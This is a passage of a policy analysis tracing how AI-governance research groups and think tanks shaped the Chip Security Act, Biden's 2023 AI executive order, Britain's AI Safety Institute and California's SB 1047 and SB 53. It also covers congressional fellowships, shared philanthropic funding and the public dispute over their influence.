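Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025. Six days later, four Republicans and four Democrats, led by Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, sponsored a House bill of the same name (*Chip Security Act*, 2025). As introduced, the House bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every export-controlled AI chip before it went abroad. It left the verification technique to Commerce and didn't mention timed messages.

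The less prominent sections are better evidence of where the ideas came from. The bill directed Commerce to study "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip functions. These match the two main mechanisms in the CNAS report. Commerce would also recommend looser export rules for chips with good security, which resembles the offer of market access in the report. It could keep a record of each chip's location and user, much like the registry that Brass and Aarne credited to Shavit and another researcher, Baker.

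One of these matches could be chance, but four in a short bill make it very likely that whoever drafted it knew the specialist literature or had advice from somebody who did. The matches don't show which organisation supplied the ideas, because they had appeared in several places by 2025. AI Frontiers mentions a report co-written by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that also favoured timing a chip's replies. Bill Foster, the leading Democratic sponsor, is a physicist who had designed chips, so he needed less help than most members would.

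The 180-day deadline is weak evidence of a link to IAPS, because American laws often use 180-day deadlines. It does also fit an IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, that existing tracking features could be working in as little as six months.

The bill's main requirement was a legal duty, which neither organisation had recommended. CNAS proposed rewarding companies for adding security features, and Brass and Aarne suggested that chip designers try location checks voluntarily. The duty came from the sponsors or from someone else who advised them.

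The House Foreign Affairs Committee changed the bill considerably before approving it in March 2026. Rehman (2026) compares the two versions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. She stresses that she has no legal experience, but she quotes the relevant clauses.

| Element | Specialist and CNAS papers | Bill in May 2025 | Committee version in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Timed replies, starting with chips at high risk of smuggling | Compulsory for all covered chips | One of about four options, which include periodic audits |
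| Deadline | 18 months to 4 years for a full security module | 180 days for location checks | One year for whichever option Commerce chooses |
| Stronger mechanisms | Operating licences and proof of how chips are used | Study within a year, and Commerce *shall* then require whatever it finds appropriate | Study within two years, and Commerce *may* then require it |
| Record of chips | A central registry | Optional | Optional |

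Rehman points out that "periodic" audits needn't be unannounced, so a company that expects inspectors could move its chips beforehand. Shavit's scheme depended on random sampling for much the same reason. Rehman also wants the record of chips, which was optional even in the original bill, to be compulsory.

She attributes the longer deadlines to pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which publicly opposed the bill in March 2026, but the drafts show that the changes began much earlier. A version dated 15 July 2025 on the House Rules Committee's website already listed on-site audits. An amendment that Huizenga's office drafted that August, also published by the House Rules Committee (2025), had the one-year deadline but still named location verification. The association could have lobbied privately in 2025, but its public opposition can't explain earlier edits. Even specialists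 can miss such changes. For example, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the bill that passed the committee using the 2025 version's wording.

### Who got the chip bill moving

The committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server company Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's new urgency to the indictment. FDD Action, the advocacy affiliate of an established foreign policy institute, urged members to support the bill in an *Action Alert* (2026) issued the day before the vote.

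In statements that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published after the vote, Huizenga credited the Trump administration's technical assistance and industry feedback. He and John Moolenaar, another Republican sponsor, presented the bill as support for Trump's AI Action Plan. But the plan came out in July 2025, two months after the bill was introduced, so it can't be the bill's source. Republican members had good reason to connect their bill to their own president's plan, and little to gain by mentioning a think tank.

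Industry's technical objection had weakened by the autumn. The industry association had called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia, one of its members, had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a location check that times replies to its own servers. Brass and Aarne's method may therefore be used even if Commerce doesn't require it, although the threat of a law could be one of Nvidia's reasons for developing the check.

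On 3 December the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill, which the House had not yet voted on, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. They attribute the chip measures' recent momentum to revelations about Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Nvidia's chief executive told Congress that he had shared nothing sensitive.

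There is strong evidence that specialist work, a good part of it by IAPS researchers, shaped the 2025 bill, but much weaker evidence that CNAS's name was necessary. Although CNAS gave the researchers a respected publisher and a defence audience, the most detailed account of location checks, which the bill puts first, is in IAPS's own paper. News about smuggling explains the bill's progress better than anything either organisation published.

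### RAND and the October 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to report the results of safety tests and how they protected the model's weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' existence. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry.

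That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, particularly the reporting rules. Its sources were a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an unnamed person who knew about the work. In the recording, a senior RAND researcher said that national security agencies had been worried about catastrophic risks from AI and had asked RAND for analysis. The researcher might have exaggerated RAND's role when talking to colleagues, and the anonymous source is hard to assess.

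RAND's public record is better evidence. In Senate testimony in the first half of 2023, its president, Jason Matheny, recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The order used the same law and required reports on all three. Few people were proposing this combination at the time, so the match suggests that the drafters used RAND's advice.

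The exact threshold probably came from elsewhere. Matheny suggested 10²⁷ *bit* operations for training runs, a unit that counts each operation once for every bit in the numbers a chip handles. With 16-bit numbers, his figure equals about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung of GovAI published that July with Shavit, Fist and others, used 10²⁶ operations as its example of a possible threshold. But 10²⁶ was also the obvious round number for anybody who wanted to cover the next generation of models and exempt existing ones, because the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

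*Frontier AI Regulation* also discussed licences for developing or releasing the most capable models. The order contained only reporting duties, probably because the president could demand information under existing law but would have needed Congress to create a licensing system. RAND's main contribution seems to have been finding a legal power the White House already had. Specialist groups can do this too, but RAND had an advantage because the agencies had approached it.

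Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular, but never finished it. The order had made the threshold of 10²⁶ operations well known. California's legislators used it in both of their main bills on advanced AI, and it is now in state law.

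### The Tony Blair Institute and Britain's testing body

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, founded by the former prime minister, advises governments on many subjects. In June 2023 Blair and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, put their names to its report on AI. It called for "Sentinel", a national laboratory to research and test safe AI. That November the government launched the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The dates suggest a neat success only if one leaves out the government's earlier decisions:

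- **22 February:** A previous report by Blair and Hague urges the government to lead the development of sovereign general-purpose AI.
- **24 April:** The government announces £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models.
- **7 June:** The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announces an international summit on AI safety.
- **13 June:** Blair and Hague propose Sentinel.
- **18 June:** The government names the investor Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair.
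- **2 November:** The taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute, still with Hogarth as chair.

The June report can't have caused the taskforce, which already had its budget seven weeks earlier. The February report came before the taskforce, and its call for sovereign AI fits the taskforce's original aims fairly well. But any influence it had would have been on the policy of building British AI models, not on testing other people's models for danger.

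The June report could still have encouraged ministers to concentrate the taskforce on safety and make it permanent. Hague had good access, having held Sunak's parliamentary seat before him. But Hogarth and his staff are a simpler explanation for both changes. Hogarth had warned publicly in April that companies were racing towards AI they might not be able to control, and he then spent the summer hiring safety researchers.

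It also isn't clear that a specialist group supplied the idea for Sentinel. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone, who later led AI policy at CLTR, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. Sentinel would have done that, and the institute does it now. However, many people were making the same argument by 2023, and an outsider can learn little about who contributed what from reports fronted by two famous politicians. This case is weak evidence that the Blair Institute had influence, and even weaker evidence of handoff.

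### Two bills and an expert report in California

In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which often means it helped write the text and will campaign for it. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly independent audit. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a disaster.

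The legislature passed SB 1047 that August despite opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The same day, he announced that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would help the state develop better rules. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047.

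Their group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. The report took no position on any particular bill, and recommended that the state "trust but verify" companies' safety claims. Wiener had by then introduced SB 53, which at first covered only whistleblower protections and a public computing centre. In July he added safety disclosures and incident reports, and said he was acting on the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and his office presented the law as building on the report he had commissioned.

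| Issue | SB 1047 (2024) | Expert report (2025) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Required, with a published version | Recommends more disclosure | Required and published by large developers |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Recommends a reporting system | Usually report within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Recommends protection | Protected |
| Outside checks | Annual audit from 2026 | Favours independent evaluation | No audit required |
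| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable, plus a shutdown capability | Neither among its recommendations | Neither required |

On one reading, the reputations of the people behind the report were decisive. Newsom had asked for the advice and could hardly ignore it, and legislators could point to experts who had no stake in the earlier fight or, in Li's case, had been on the other side of it. The report also came from institutions that work closely with the technology industry, which made it harder to dismiss as the work of people hostile to AI.

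On the other reading, SB 53 passed because it demanded less. It kept some of the duties that the vetoed SB 1047 would have placed on AI developers, but dropped the provisions that companies had most disliked. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified support, endorsed SB 53. The most useful evidence is the treatment of audits. The experts favoured outside checks, and the July version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. If the experts' standing had been decisive, the requirement should have been more likely to survive.

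When he vetoed SB 1047, the governor objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and left out risks from smaller ones. Yet he signed SB 53, which was even narrower because it kept the 10²⁶ threshold and reserved its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Either he cared more about the burden on companies than about the threshold, or the politics had changed. The attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, which failed that July, may have given California a reason to show it could act.

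In a roughly comparable case, New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 without first commissioning such a report, after negotiating changes that brought the law close to SB 53. This suggests that a modest bill can pass without such names attached, although New York could copy a law that already had them. SB 53's weaker text probably mattered more than the names. The report helped Newsom publicly reverse his position and gave Wiener an occasion to restore the disclosure rules.

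The governor moved the subject from SB 1047's sponsors to experts he had picked, a handoff the specialist groups did not choose. AI safety groups then returned to the direct route, with the youth-led group Encode and the Secure AI Project among the sponsors of SB 53.

### Partners, credit and changes in transit

| Case | Who brought in the institution | Who got public credit | How the proposal changed |
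|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | IAPS and CNAS researchers, by working together | The administration and industry | Compulsory location checks became one option among several |
| Biden's order | National security agencies, which asked RAND | The White House, and RAND after a leak | Licensing disappeared and reporting remained |
| British testing body | The Blair Institute itself | Sunak's government | A proposed new laboratory became an expansion of an existing taskforce |
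| California | The governor | The experts and the governor | Audits, shutdown and limits on release disappeared |

A specialist group helped choose the partner only in the chip case. Government picked the institution in two of the others, so a specialist group's best chance of influence may be to get its work in advance to whoever officials are likely to consult. *Frontier AI Regulation* may have had influence in this way, since it was published three months before Biden's order and several of its authors worked with established institutions.

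Huizenga and Newsom each gave public credit where it was politically useful. Huizenga named the president, who was from his own party, and Newsom named the experts he had appointed. Neither had to lie, but anyone relying on their statements would conclude that IAPS and the sponsors of SB 1047 had contributed nothing.

In every case, officials were more willing to collect information than to restrict what companies did. Biden's order and SB 53 make companies report, and the committee's version of the chip bill lets Commerce rely on audits. The British institute can test models but has no legal power to block their release. The cause is more likely that governments resist strong restrictions on AI companies, whoever proposes them, than that established partners cut whatever they think officials will refuse. METR's proposal also lost its commitment to stop, even though no think tank took it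 to California.

All four cases are also well known because government acted. When a think tank declines a proposal, or publishes it and nobody in government responds, there is usually no bill to examine and no reporting on where the idea came from. These cases can therefore show how a handoff works, but they can't be used to estimate how often one succeeds.

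## Staff placements, shared funders and the dispute over influence

Advocates of chip tracking moved between IAPS, CNAS and other Washington institutes while making much the same argument. Such moves appear in staffing and grant records, which outsiders can check more easily than private conversations. These records can show who was in a position to influence a decision and who paid them, but rarely what they wrote or said after arriving.

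### How a fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit founded in 2022, pays specialists in AI and biotechnology to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. By January 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing another 35, its largest group so far, according to its job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026).

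Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the terms of the 2027 fellowship. Applicants answer written questions, have interviews and reference checks, and do a short paid work test. Those selected train part-time from January to March, learning how the government works and how to write a memo. They then approach hosts, with Horizon providing introductions and interview practice, and nearly all find a place. Most fellows stay for a year, with a possible second term. Junior fellows stay for six months and can go only to think tanks.

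Horizon pays a mid-level fellow a salary of $130,000, plus $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. The total is about $150,000 a year, and the host pays nothing. In Hall and Deardorff's theory this is a very large legislative subsidy. It may also be harder to divert to other subjects than a briefing is. An office that saves ten hours because of a good briefing can use them for farm policy, but it can't easily reassign an AI specialist to farm policy.

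The host directs the fellow's work, so Horizon has no formal say over what she drafts. Horizon has influence earlier, when it chooses whom to train and which hosts to introduce them to. The think tank placements also matter for handoff, because an institute with an AI fellow on staff can judge a specialist group's proposal without relying entirely on that group, which should make the institute more willing to adopt a good one.

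TechCongress is an older programme that places technologists only in Congress. Khan writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that it has placed nearly 140 since 2015, and describes the experience as "a master's in Congress". For 2027 it offers early-career fellows the equivalent of $78,000 a year and senior fellows $100,600. Each fellow reports to a senior staffer in the host office, and the duties that TechCongress (2026) advertises include writing legislation.

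TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists the offices and subjects of the 15 fellows in the 2026 class. Eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee. Nine have AI among their subjects, and another works on export controls and semiconductors.

TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts 35 alumni who became full-time congressional staff, 27 per cent of the 130 fellows placed by then. Horizon's figure is over 90 per cent, but it covers any full-time role in "policy and government", so the two can't be compared. Fellows who stay on as staff probably matter more than the fellowships themselves, since a permanent committee aide can handle the same subject through several bills.

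Horizon has also started a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. According to Opportunity Desk, it recruited experienced people in the summer of 2026 to start work on AI security in executive branch offices as soon as possible. Under Kingdon's theory, this timing makes sense, because specialists are more useful to officials who are already looking for answers.

### Who may pay for a congressional aide

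Outside organisations commonly fund congressional fellows. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon alongside programmes for geologists, veterans and health professionals. Both chambers allow such funding, but their conditions differ in important ways.

House members choose their own fellows but may not raise money for them. The House Ethics Committee tells members not to assign a fellow duties that bring the sponsor "any direct or indirect benefit". Senate fellows may not work on issues related to the interest of the company or industry that funds them, according to *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

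The Senate also requires a fellow's supervisor to disclose, on hiring, every quarter and on departure, who pays the fellow and how much. The House has no such rule, according to POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. POGO reviewed more than 2,000 Senate forms for *Congress Needs More Transparency to Reduce Industry Influence* and concluded that senators did not follow the rules consistently.

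These rules fit a drug company that pays a fellow to work on drug prices much better than they fit a philanthropist with strong views about AI. Horizon earns nothing if Congress tightens export controls, so a fellow who works on them arguably brings her sponsor no benefit. The donor behind Horizon may badly want tighter controls, but the donor isn't the sponsor and wouldn't want them for profit. A House office could therefore follow the rules exactly without resolving the critics' objection.

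The Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021) requires a fellowship to be mainly for the fellow's education and not mainly a way to get the office's work done. This requirement also fits awkwardly with practice, because understaffed offices want fellows who do real work, and programmes recruit fellows by promising them such work. Drafting a bill, for example, is educational but is also the main official activity of a legislature.

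Executive agencies can borrow staff under a different law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows a nonprofit to keep paying an employee it lends to a federal agency. Federal law bars the borrowed employee from taking part in matters that affect her own finances or her employer's. This restriction, too, covers financial interests but not personal convictions.

### What a fellow's presence can prove

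A November 2025 Washington Examiner investigation, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, connected Horizon's placements to export controls. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. One Horizon fellow had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government.

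The investigation's most prominent example was the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, which hosted a Horizon fellow while it was writing letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for the best chips. When the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, Banks's office did not answer.

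This shows that the fellow had an opportunity to influence the GAIN AI Act, but little more. Banks chose the fellow, and a senator who already worries about Chinese technology has good reason to ask for one who knows about chips. His existing views could therefore explain both the placement and the Act. The placement also didn't secure the Act's passage, since Congress left it out of the final defence bill that December.

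The history of the Chip Security Act gives even more reason for caution. At the end of 2025 Rahul Hebbar, a former TechCongress fellow, took a staff job at the House Foreign Affairs Committee covering export controls on emerging technology. In January another fellow, Alexander Koch, joined the majority staff to work on export controls and semiconductors. Two months later the committee approved its weaker version of the bill, which counts against the view that fellowships give outside groups control of the text. But the weakening had begun the previous summer, so these two appointments can't have started it. Outsiders can't tell what either man contributed without the committee's working drafts, showing who made each edit.

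Offices usually ask for an AI fellow because they plan to work on AI, so some might introduce AI bills without one. If 12 of 15 host offices would have introduced an AI bill anyway, a reporter who looked at all 15 would find 12 apparent cases of influence where there was none. A better comparison would match each host office with a similar one that asked for a fellow and didn't get one. Horizon and TechCongress could attempt this because they have records of which offices didn't get a fellow.

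### Secondments in Britain

In Britain, organisations usually place staff in government through secondments, lending an employee to a department. The employee keeps her old job, takes instructions from the department and follows civil service rules on confidentiality and impartiality. The organisation and the department agree who pays her. Departments settle these arrangements one at a time, so Britain has no figures equivalent to Horizon's cohort numbers.

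Markus Anderljung of GovAI worked on AI policy on secondment to the Cabinet Office, some years before he helped draft the EU's code of practice. A secondment like this teaches researchers what officials need and leaves them with former colleagues in government who will talk to them. That may help their organisation for years, even if they never mention its proposals during the secondment.

Others have moved into government permanently. Jade Leung helped build GovAI, worked on governance at OpenAI and then joined the British government's AI taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, where she became chief technology officer. The government pays her, so outside salaries are not an issue in her case. She presumably brought her professional network and views with her, as anyone hired for expertise does.

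### From CSET to the October 2022 chip controls

The best-known case of researchers moving into government concerns semiconductor export controls. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of American equipment for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories without a licence. Researchers at CSET had been writing about such controls since 2019, and several of them were working in the White House by 2021.

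| Person | Position at CSET | Government post |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | Senior White House post on technology and national security, from March 2021 to mid-2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow | Senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), from January 2021 |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow and lead author on chips | Director on the NSC's technology staff, from 2021 |
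| Ben Buchanan | Head of research on AI and cybersecurity | White House science office from 2021, then the NSC |

Khan's papers are the most relevant. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), he and Carrick Flynn pointed out that companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made almost all the equipment for making advanced chips. They argued that if those countries refused to sell the equipment, China would have to keep importing chips, which the countries could then withhold from particular users, such as the military. The Brookings Institution published the paper in a series on China that Chhabra helped to run, so an established think tank had brought CSET's argument to a Washington audience before Khan or Chhabra went to the White House.

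The rule on manufacturing equipment follows this reasoning closely, but two other features of the 2022 controls do not. Khan had stressed that controls should be multilateral, but the United States acted alone at first and persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to join later. Khan and Flynn had also wanted China to keep depending on imported chips, but the government restricted exports of the best AI chips to all of China.

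The claim that CSET's research influenced the controls passes Van Evera's hoop test, which can rule a claim out but can't confirm it, because the papers came first and the people who wrote them had access. Matheny had become head of RAND in July, so he can't have taken part in the final decision as an official, but Chhabra was still in his post. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that keeping a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough, and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". This change of objective by a very senior official explains the breadth of the controls better than the CSET papers do.

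The Trump administration began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to stop sales of the most advanced lithography machines to China, so the idea of restricting equipment did not start with CSET. In December 2020 the administration restricted American sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The Biden team may have hired Khan and his colleagues because it had already decided to go further and needed people who knew the supply chain.

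Former CSET staff very likely shaped the details of the controls. They had jobs that covered the subject, and hardly anybody else in government had mapped which machines China could not replace. It is much less certain that CSET as an organisation was necessary for the controls to happen, partly because these people might have acquired the same knowledge somewhere else. However, CSET's funding gave them two years to study the supply chain in detail, and a more conventional job might not have.

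After moving to RAND, Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner. The government had just tightened its 2022 rules. Matheny had now worked on export controls as head of a research centre, as an official and as head of an established think tank. Counting these roles as three separate sources of support for the controls would exaggerate how many people had been persuaded independently.

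### One funder behind many of the groups

Most of these organisations share a funder, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It was originally set up to give away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation is Good Ventures. The figures below come from Open Philanthropy's announcements, except those for Horizon, which come from the Washington Examiner, and the one for the Foundation for American Innovation, which comes from The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality*.

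| Recipient | What it does | Known support |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Specialist group | $3.7 million in early 2024 |
| CLTR | Specialist group | £4 million over three years, plus matching funds |
| CSET | University research centre | $55 million at its start in 2019, with large grants later |
| RAND | Established think tank | More than $15 million in 2023 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Think tank | $976,000 in two grants |
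| Horizon | Staff placements | $2.9 million to start, then $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023 |

GovAI names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as a funder too, and Coefficient has also paid for AI work at CNAS, so both organisations in the chip-tracking handoff had the same backer. GovAI also shared that backer with the Foundation for American Innovation, which published Sam Manning's paper on AI and jobs.

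Some recipients depend on this money more than others. RAND's $15 million is about 6 per cent of a year's revenue, so RAND could manage without it, although its AI researchers might not. CSET and the specialist groups would have to shrink drastically. Such groups have a reason to avoid annoying their funder even if the funder never asks for anything. The repost *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes a biosecurity researcher who called the movement's spread through Washington "an epic infiltration" and insisted on anonymity to avoid blowback from funders. One person's fear is weak evidence of how the funders behave, but it suggests that published criticism from inside the field may understate what people think.

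A common funder makes handoff easier in fairly mundane ways. It can pay for the think tank fellow who has time to read a specialist group's paper. Its staff know both organisations' plans and can introduce the people involved. People at the two organisations also meet at the same events and have often been through the same fellowships. The illustrative comparison of the two routes assumed a 0.15 probability that a think tank would adopt a specialist group's proposal, which made handoff worth 0.0315. If a shared funder doubles that probability, the value of handoff doubles to 0.063, about three times the value of the direct route.

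But officials may discount a recommendation if they learn about the shared funder. If this cuts the chance that they act on it from 0.50 to 0.25, the gain disappears.

The funder also decides which organisations can try either route. Coefficient Giving has at least begun hiring to address the lack of political expertise that the Center for AI Policy's director blamed for the organisation's closure. In the summer of 2026 it advertised several founding roles in US AI policy grantmaking, based in Washington, on the *Opportunities Board* of the effective altruism website. Grantmakers who know Congress better may choose better projects, but their preferences will also have more effect on which proposals legislators see.

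### When two endorsements count as one

An aide will find a recommendation more convincing if she hears it from both a specialist group and an established think tank than if she hears it from only one. How much more convincing depends on whether the two reached it independently.

Suppose 30 per cent of AI proposals are sound, and each organisation endorses 80 per cent of sound proposals and 40 per cent of unsound ones. One endorsement raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 30 to 46 per cent. A second, independent endorsement raises it to 63 per cent. If the second organisation always follows the first, the chance stays at 46 per cent.

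Shared funding usually produces something in between. Suppose the second organisation copies the first organisation's verdict half the time and otherwise judges for itself. Both then endorse a sound proposal with probability 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72, and an unsound one with probability 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.28. The chance that a proposal with both endorsements is sound is 0.3 × 0.72 / (0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.28), or about 52 per cent. An aide who doesn't know about the connection will estimate it at 63 per cent.

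If a funder prefers applicants who already share its view of the risks, its grantees will tend to make the same mistakes, even if it never tells them what to say. So a promise of editorial independence, even if everyone keeps it, doesn't fully answer the objection. But organisations with the same funder do sometimes disagree, and a funder that supports both the Foundation for American Innovation, which is on the right, and groups with mostly liberal staff is funding at least some variety of views. An endorsement from someone who usually opposes the funder's other grantees should count for more than one from a close ally.

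### Politico's reporting and the argument since

The dispute became public in October 2023, when Politico reported that Horizon was paying AI fellows in key Senate offices and that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon. According to an extract in The Living Library, the fellows were already involved in negotiations over AI rules. Critics feared that the network's concern with long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules restricting technology companies. In December, Politico published its story about RAND and Biden's executive order, noting that Open Philanthropy also funded RAND.

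Tim Stretton of POGO made the sharpest ethical complaint, saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and calling this a conflict of interest. His description is a bit loose, because Horizon's main donor is a philanthropist, not an AI company. But the donor has had ties to the industry. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, as Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* notes, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

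Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum, and that hosts direct the fellows' work. It also says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which supports the claim about party balance. It also quoted a source close to Horizon who had socialised with the fellows and found some of them sceptical of export controls. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation. This is decent evidence that Horizon doesn't require its fellows to hold particular views, but their views could still be mildly skewed, since people who worry about AI are more likely to apply for a job working on it.

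In 2023, critics complained that talk of extinction protected technology companies from immediate regulation. By 2025 the main critics were the companies and their allies, who complained that the same network wanted to regulate them too much. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI suggested that some safety advocates were acting for themselves or for billionaires behind the scenes, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025). Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics of the industry. The 2023 and 2025 complaints about regulation could both be true, but of different proposals. For example, a licensing scheme might suit large companies by keeping out small ones, while an obligation to report thefts would mostly be a burden.

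The dispute over influence extended to journalism fellowships. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to work in newsrooms, and its funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained to NBC News that a Tarbell fellow had written its story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofit critics, even though the Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. OpenAI did not dispute the story itself. NBC then added a disclosure (Tani, 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*).

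Tarbell said it never directs coverage, and Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in editorial decisions. Tani notes that fellows had produced stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. NBC's late disclosure was the clearest failure in the episode and was avoidable. A review in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that safety and regulation were among the fellows' most frequent subjects. This is weaker evidence, because they are also among the most frequent subjects for AI reporters generally.

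In September 2026 the same newspaper reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI's harms (Crozier, 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). This charge is more serious than the one against philanthropists, because a company could use apparently independent groups to obtain rules that hurt its competitors. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a political committee that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

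"Allies" covers relationships of very different strength. The word could describe a donor who owns shares in Anthropic, a former colleague of its founders, or a person who merely agrees with them. The most useful test is whether the groups take positions against the company's interests. Some have done so. In 2024, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, another Open Philanthropy grantee, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, while Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill. This is only one case, and a group could oppose Anthropic on one bill and help it on the next.

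Partisan versions of the criticism rely heavily on large totals. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* puts Coefficient Giving's grants at $3.9 billion and its backer's political donations at $135 million, all to Democrats. The donations are relevant to whether Republicans should regard the network as neutral, but the grant total is a poor measure of AI funding because much of the money went to global health, including malaria prevention. The blog Pixel Envy called the New York Post's use of the report deceptive.

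In a November 2024 letter, Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general to look into foreign influence on American AI policy and questioned whether GovAI, a British organisation, should have registered as a foreign agent. The letter didn't prove its accusation, but it shows a risk that a foreign organisation runs by taking proposals directly to government, and that an American think tank doesn't.

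### The comparison with industry

The groups' defenders often reply that companies do far more of the same. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the most systematic account of how companies influence policy. The researchers interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about regulatory capture, which they define as an outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence.

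They identified 15 mechanisms of influence. Fifteen of the 17 interviewees mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. Ten described academic capture, where companies influence researchers who then influence officials, and nine said companies control information that government lacks. They also listed the movement of staff between companies and government, but it was not among the four mechanisms interviewees mentioned most.

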